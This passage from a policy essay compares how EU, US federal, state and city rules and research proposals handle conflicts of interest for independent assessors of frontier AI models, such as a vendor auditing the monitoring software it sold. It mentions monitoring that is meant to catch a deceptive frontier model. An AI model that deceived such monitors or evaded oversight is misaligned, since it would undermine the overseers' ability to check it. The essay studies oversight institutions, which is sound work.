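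Competition between developers may help a little. A developer that dismissed METR or Apollo for being critical would face awkward questions if its rivals kept using the same assessor, and the publicity over OpenAI's narrow terms shows that observers already make such comparisons. But the same competition could lead developers to choose the assessor that asks for the least access, as manufacturers could once choose the certifier that announced its visits.

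## What laws and proposals require of an independent AI assessor

OpenAI and Anthropic set the terms for their embedded evaluators by private agreement. A law could set those terms instead and specify whether a firm that sells monitoring software to a developer may also assess that developer's monitoring. A European Union law would almost certainly bar such a firm from doing the assessment, but it does not apply to frontier models. The texts that do apply mostly leave the question open.

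### Notified bodies under the AI Act

Article 31 of the EU's AI Act sets the rules for notified bodies that check high-risk AI systems before sale. Paragraph 4 requires a notified body to be independent of the system's provider, of any other operator with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors. Under a rule like this, Anthropic's investment in Goodfire would matter even when Goodfire was assessing OpenAI, because Anthropic competes with OpenAI.

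Paragraph 5 bars the notified body, its top managers and its assessors from direct involvement in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. It also bars them from any other activity that might conflict with their independent judgement, particularly consultancy. ISO's rule for product certifiers is narrower because it mainly concerns the product the certifier is judging. Paragraph 9 requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless their member state takes on the liability.

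Few AI systems will need assessment by a notified body. The Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, including education, hiring and policing. In seven of them, providers check their own systems. In the eighth, biometrics, which includes software that identifies people by their faces, a provider may choose to do the same if it fully applies approved European standards. Those standards are late, so some biometric providers may need a notified body at first. AI built into products such as medical devices goes through the existing checks for those products, which often involve a notified body. A separate chapter of the Act covers frontier models and does not use notified bodies.

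### Outside evaluators in the code of practice

That chapter requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks. They can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. A developer that signs the code agrees to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate its models, as well as testing them itself.

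The code lets a developer skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if the developer looked for qualified evaluators and could not find any. The code's example of an adequate search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. A developer that finds no evaluators must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it may still release the model.

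The second exception makes the definition of a qualified evaluator unusually important. A loose definition lets a developer hire a friendly firm, while a very strict one makes it easier for the developer to report that nobody qualified.

The European Commission's AI Office is working on a way to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026, according to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators should be free from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". Nineteen organisations took part, and some suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office chose them partly for their experience in evaluating general-purpose AI models, so many were presumably commenting on how they would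 be scored themselves. They know the work best, but the AI Office should also hear from people who will rely on the evaluations. The Office published its response in October and describes its views as open to change.

Scoring assessors on independence could allow more flexibility over software contracts than a ban would. A firm that earns 2% of its income from a developer might lose a few points, while one that earns half might fail. But if the AI Office adds the scores together, a high technical score could offset a serious conflict of interest. A separate minimum score for independence would prevent this.

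The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. Those experts must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. This is the strictest rule in the Act that could apply to someone assessing a frontier model, but it covers only evaluations that the Commission orders.

### The White House accord

President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. A company should have internal controls over its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess them, and an independent committee of the board to receive everyone's reports.

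The board committee resembles the audit committees that American law strengthened after Enron, and it gives the outside assessor someone to report to besides the managers in charge of the controls. But the accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will stick to self-regulation. The accord leaves room for later laws, though Basu (2026) calls its reference to them vague in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

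The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, the White House published deadlines that the companies had agreed to, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor and form its internal safety team. By 31 January, it should have minimum internal standards for its technical controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

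This order is awkward because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to check. Four weeks is also a short time to find a new assessor, so the companies are likely to turn to firms they already know, which may include their suppliers.

Desai, of the audit firm Schellman, objects that the accord does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore fulfill the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Besides disclosure, she recommends minimum qualifications for assessors and independent checks on their work, with accreditation where appropriate.

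Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, so it would gain from rules that favoured them. Readers can check her criticism of the accord themselves by looking for the missing definitions. Her interest matters more to the case for accreditation, which could exclude research groups that understand frontier models well but lack the paperwork. She concedes that experience in assurance does not automatically qualify a firm to assess every part of an AI system, and she warns against a process too expensive for small developers.

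### Licensed verifiers in a draft federal law

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft of 2 June 2026, would make outside audits compulsory. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the draft, which has no bill number. The White House has since preferred a voluntary approach.

The draft's audit rules apply to "large frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, counting their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each would have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO) within a year of the law's passage and every six months after that. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would license the IVOs.

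Section 112 requires an IVO to demonstrate "its independence from the artificial intelligence industry" to get a licence, and the IVO loses the licence if a material change compromises that independence. It must report its sources of funding and revenue and audit its own staff and leaders for ties to the industry. After each audit, its lead partner must certify in writing that the IVO has no conflicts of interest. But the draft leaves the definition of a conflict to later regulations. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act lists services that auditors may not sell, while the draft has no such list for IVOs.

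Which firms this wording excludes depends on how literally it is read, as with the AI Evaluator Forum's September letter. A strict regulator would exclude a firm that sold monitoring software to any developer, while a more lenient one might exclude only firms with large or controlling ties to developers.

The draft does more to reduce the assessor's dependence on the developer for access. Developers would have to give the IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and could pay up to $1 million a day for refusing. The IVO would have to describe any material limits in its report. The Center could also order extra audits to reproduce earlier findings, much as the backchecks in Gujarat repeated auditors' readings. An IVO would therefore depend less on the developer's goodwill than Transluce or Apollo does at OpenAI. But the developer would still choose its IVO, and could presumably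 choose another six months later.

The IVO must also recommend corrective actions and then give a signed opinion on whether the developer's response is adequate. This could create a new conflict, because if the developer does exactly what the IVO recommended, the IVO is judging its own advice. ISO's rules for certifiers of AI management systems avoid this by forbidding certifiers to recommend specific solutions.

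The IVO must also report within seven days if it decides that one of its earlier favourable findings no longer holds. Yet the Center must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out not to meet the required level of safety. An IVO that honestly corrects a finding could therefore lose its licence and its business. Letting it keep its licence if it promptly reports its own error would solve most of this problem.

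The required level of safety is hard to check. A model passes if the developer has reduced its catastrophic risks enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh them. Two honest assessors could disagree widely about that, so unconscious bias could easily affect the result. Outsiders would find this bias difficult to detect because the audit reports would go to the Center and be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The Center would publish only summaries of the findings across audits.

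The audit rules would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. The first audit would be due after one year, so each developer might go through only four or five audits before the rules expired.

### State and city laws

The draft would also stop states from specifically regulating the development of AI models for three years. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to report the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess a new model. The law does not require developers to hire an evaluator, and it sets no test of an evaluator's independence. California is still working out how to implement the law, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that the state's choices will affect AI policy well beyond its borders.

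An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. The act relies on disclosure, much as SB 53 does.

New York City has a much more precise rule, but it covers only AI software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Since July 2023, the city has enforced a law requiring employers to get an independent bias audit of this software. An auditor is not independent if it has ever been involved in using, developing or distributing the software. During the audit, it also may not have an employment relationship with the employer or the vendor, or a direct or material indirect financial interest in either.

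The rule would disqualify the maker of a hiring tool from auditing it, whatever the maker disclosed. This would exclude few qualified people, because the audit mostly compares how often the software selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, which a statistician can do without having built the software. Judging whether a monitoring system would catch a deceptive frontier model takes far more specialised knowledge, so a similar ban for that work could exclude more of the qualified people.

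### What researchers propose

Brundage and colleagues recommend a fuller set of safeguards for frontier audits. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and wait out a cooling-off period before moving between industry and auditing. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, and for a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that inspects American accounting firms. The government would approve this body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

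The paper also describes four AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits by how much the auditors take on trust. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the developer tells them. At the highest, they could rule out any significant deception by the developer, but nobody yet knows how to do this in practice. The levels address a weakness that conflict-of-interest rules miss, since TÜV Rheinland could have believed PIP's documents even with no financial interest in the company.

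The authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, AIUC and UL Solutions, all of which might get more work if frontier audits became routine. They have less reason to want strict limits on their own ties, so their support for cooling-off periods and disclosure is more persuasive than their support for more auditing. (The paper notes that its authors do not necessarily endorse every claim in it.)

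*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a way to stop developers from paying their assessors directly. Leading developers would instead pay into an AI Assessment Fund, contributing perhaps 0.05% of what they invest in developing general-purpose AI. The paper estimates this contribution at about $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies. An independent non-profit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund. The fund would choose and pay the assessors and move them to a different developer after a set period. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference, and developers that retaliated would face sanctions.

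The fund would choose assessors as well as pay them, so it would follow the Gujarat experiment more closely than a simple payment pool would. It would still depend on developers' willingness to keep contributing, though a legal duty to contribute would reduce that dependence. Under the proposal, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, could provide the first money, which might also give it influence over who runs the fund.

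A fund would do less to reduce the conflict of interest created by an assessor's other sales. The software firm in the opening example made $50,000 a year in profit from auditing the developer and $400,000 from selling it software. If the fund paid for the audit, the developer could no longer threaten the $50,000, but it could still cancel the software contract. Over five years, the firm's gain from staying silent would fall only from $2.25 million to $2 million, and the chance of exposure needed to keep it honest would fall from 45% to 40%. The fund would also need a rule against hiring a developer's suppliers to assess that developer.

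### The software firm under each text

The table assumes that the firm sells the developer monitoring software under an ordinary contract and that neither company owns shares in the other. The developer then asks the firm to assess the same monitoring.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | May the firm do the assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 31 | EU law | Barred, but frontier models do not need a notified body |
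| AI Act, experts appointed by the Commission | EU law | Barred |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | Voluntary | Software sales not addressed, but the evaluator must be independent |
| Scoring plan from the European Commission | In development | Not settled; the contract would probably lower the firm's score |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Not addressed |
| Draft law by Obernolte and Trahan | Discussion draft | Must disclose its revenue sources to the regulator; probably barred, depending on later regulations |
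| California's SB 53 | In force | Not addressed |
| New York City's bias-audit rules | In force | Not addressed, because they cover only hiring and promotion tools; a similar rule for monitoring would bar the firm |
| Proposal by Brundage and colleagues | Proposal | Must disclose, and might not count as independent |
| Fund proposed by Koivula and Tlaie | Proposal | Not addressed; the fund would set its own eligibility rules |
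| AEF-1 | Voluntary standard | Must disclose |

An American developer could therefore hire the firm today and count the result towards its promise under the accord. If the firm followed AEF-1, readers would learn about the software contract but would have to guess how much it had affected the verdict.

### Should a careless assessor pay?

Liability could discourage bad assessments even where no rule disqualifies the assessor. If people harmed by a dangerous model could sue an assessor that had carelessly approved it, the assessor would lose more by missing or hiding a fault. A lawsuit might also expose the assessor's working papers. In the Schmitt case, the EU's Court of Justice left it to national law whether patients could claim damages from a notified body. The AI Act's insurance requirement should help any successful claimants collect damages.

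By contrast, the draft by Obernolte and Trahan would make a licensed IVO immune from almost all claims for losses when a catastrophic risk in a model it had audited materialised. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. If an IVO knowingly approved a dangerous model that then caused $2 billion in property damage but injured no one, the property owners could not sue the IVO.

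There is a reasonable argument for giving assessors some protection from liability. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An assessor that charged $200,000 per audit would need the fees from 5,000 audits to pay $1 billion. Few small assessors could buy that much insurance, and unlimited liability might leave only firms too careless or too poor to worry about it. Assessors might also refuse to examine the most dangerous models, which most need examining.

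A cap on damages would meet most of these concerns without removing liability entirely. Brundage and colleagues favour limited legal protection for auditors who follow best practice, designed so that victims still have a remedy. Congress could also deny immunity to any IVO that falsely certified it had no conflicts of interest. An honest assessor can avoid making a false certification much more easily than it can predict how a new model will behave.

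### Would strict rules leave enough assessors?

Many of the people who can assess a frontier model learned how at a frontier developer. Koivula and Tlaie point out that such people may still hold shares in a former employer and be unable to sell them yet. Others work for groups that sell tools to developers or take money from investors in AI. If a law excluded everyone with a tie to the industry, the remaining assessors might be independent but unable to recognise a serious fault. There could also be too few of them, as happened under Europe's medical device rules, which left manufacturers queuing for too few notified bodies.

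The comparison with medical devices exaggerates the danger for frontier AI, because there are thousands of devices but only a few frontier developers. METR has six staff inside Anthropic, and Apollo is sending six to OpenAI. At that rate, the six companies that signed the accord would need 36 people. Neither team is assessing a whole company, but even if a full audit took five times as many people, the six companies would need 180. The Commission also found 20 organisations with enough relevant experience to invite to its workshop, though some may have conflicts of their own.

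The shortage is therefore likely to be of particular skills rather than of people overall. That is a good reason to phase in strict rules and to avoid excluding people for minor or long-past ties, but a weaker reason to let a vendor assess its own product, because the vendor can share its knowledge without writing the assessment. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors who lack some of the necessary expertise could subcontract or form consortia. The software firm could explain how its alarms work and hand over its records, and a team with nothing to sell the developer could run its own tests and write the report.
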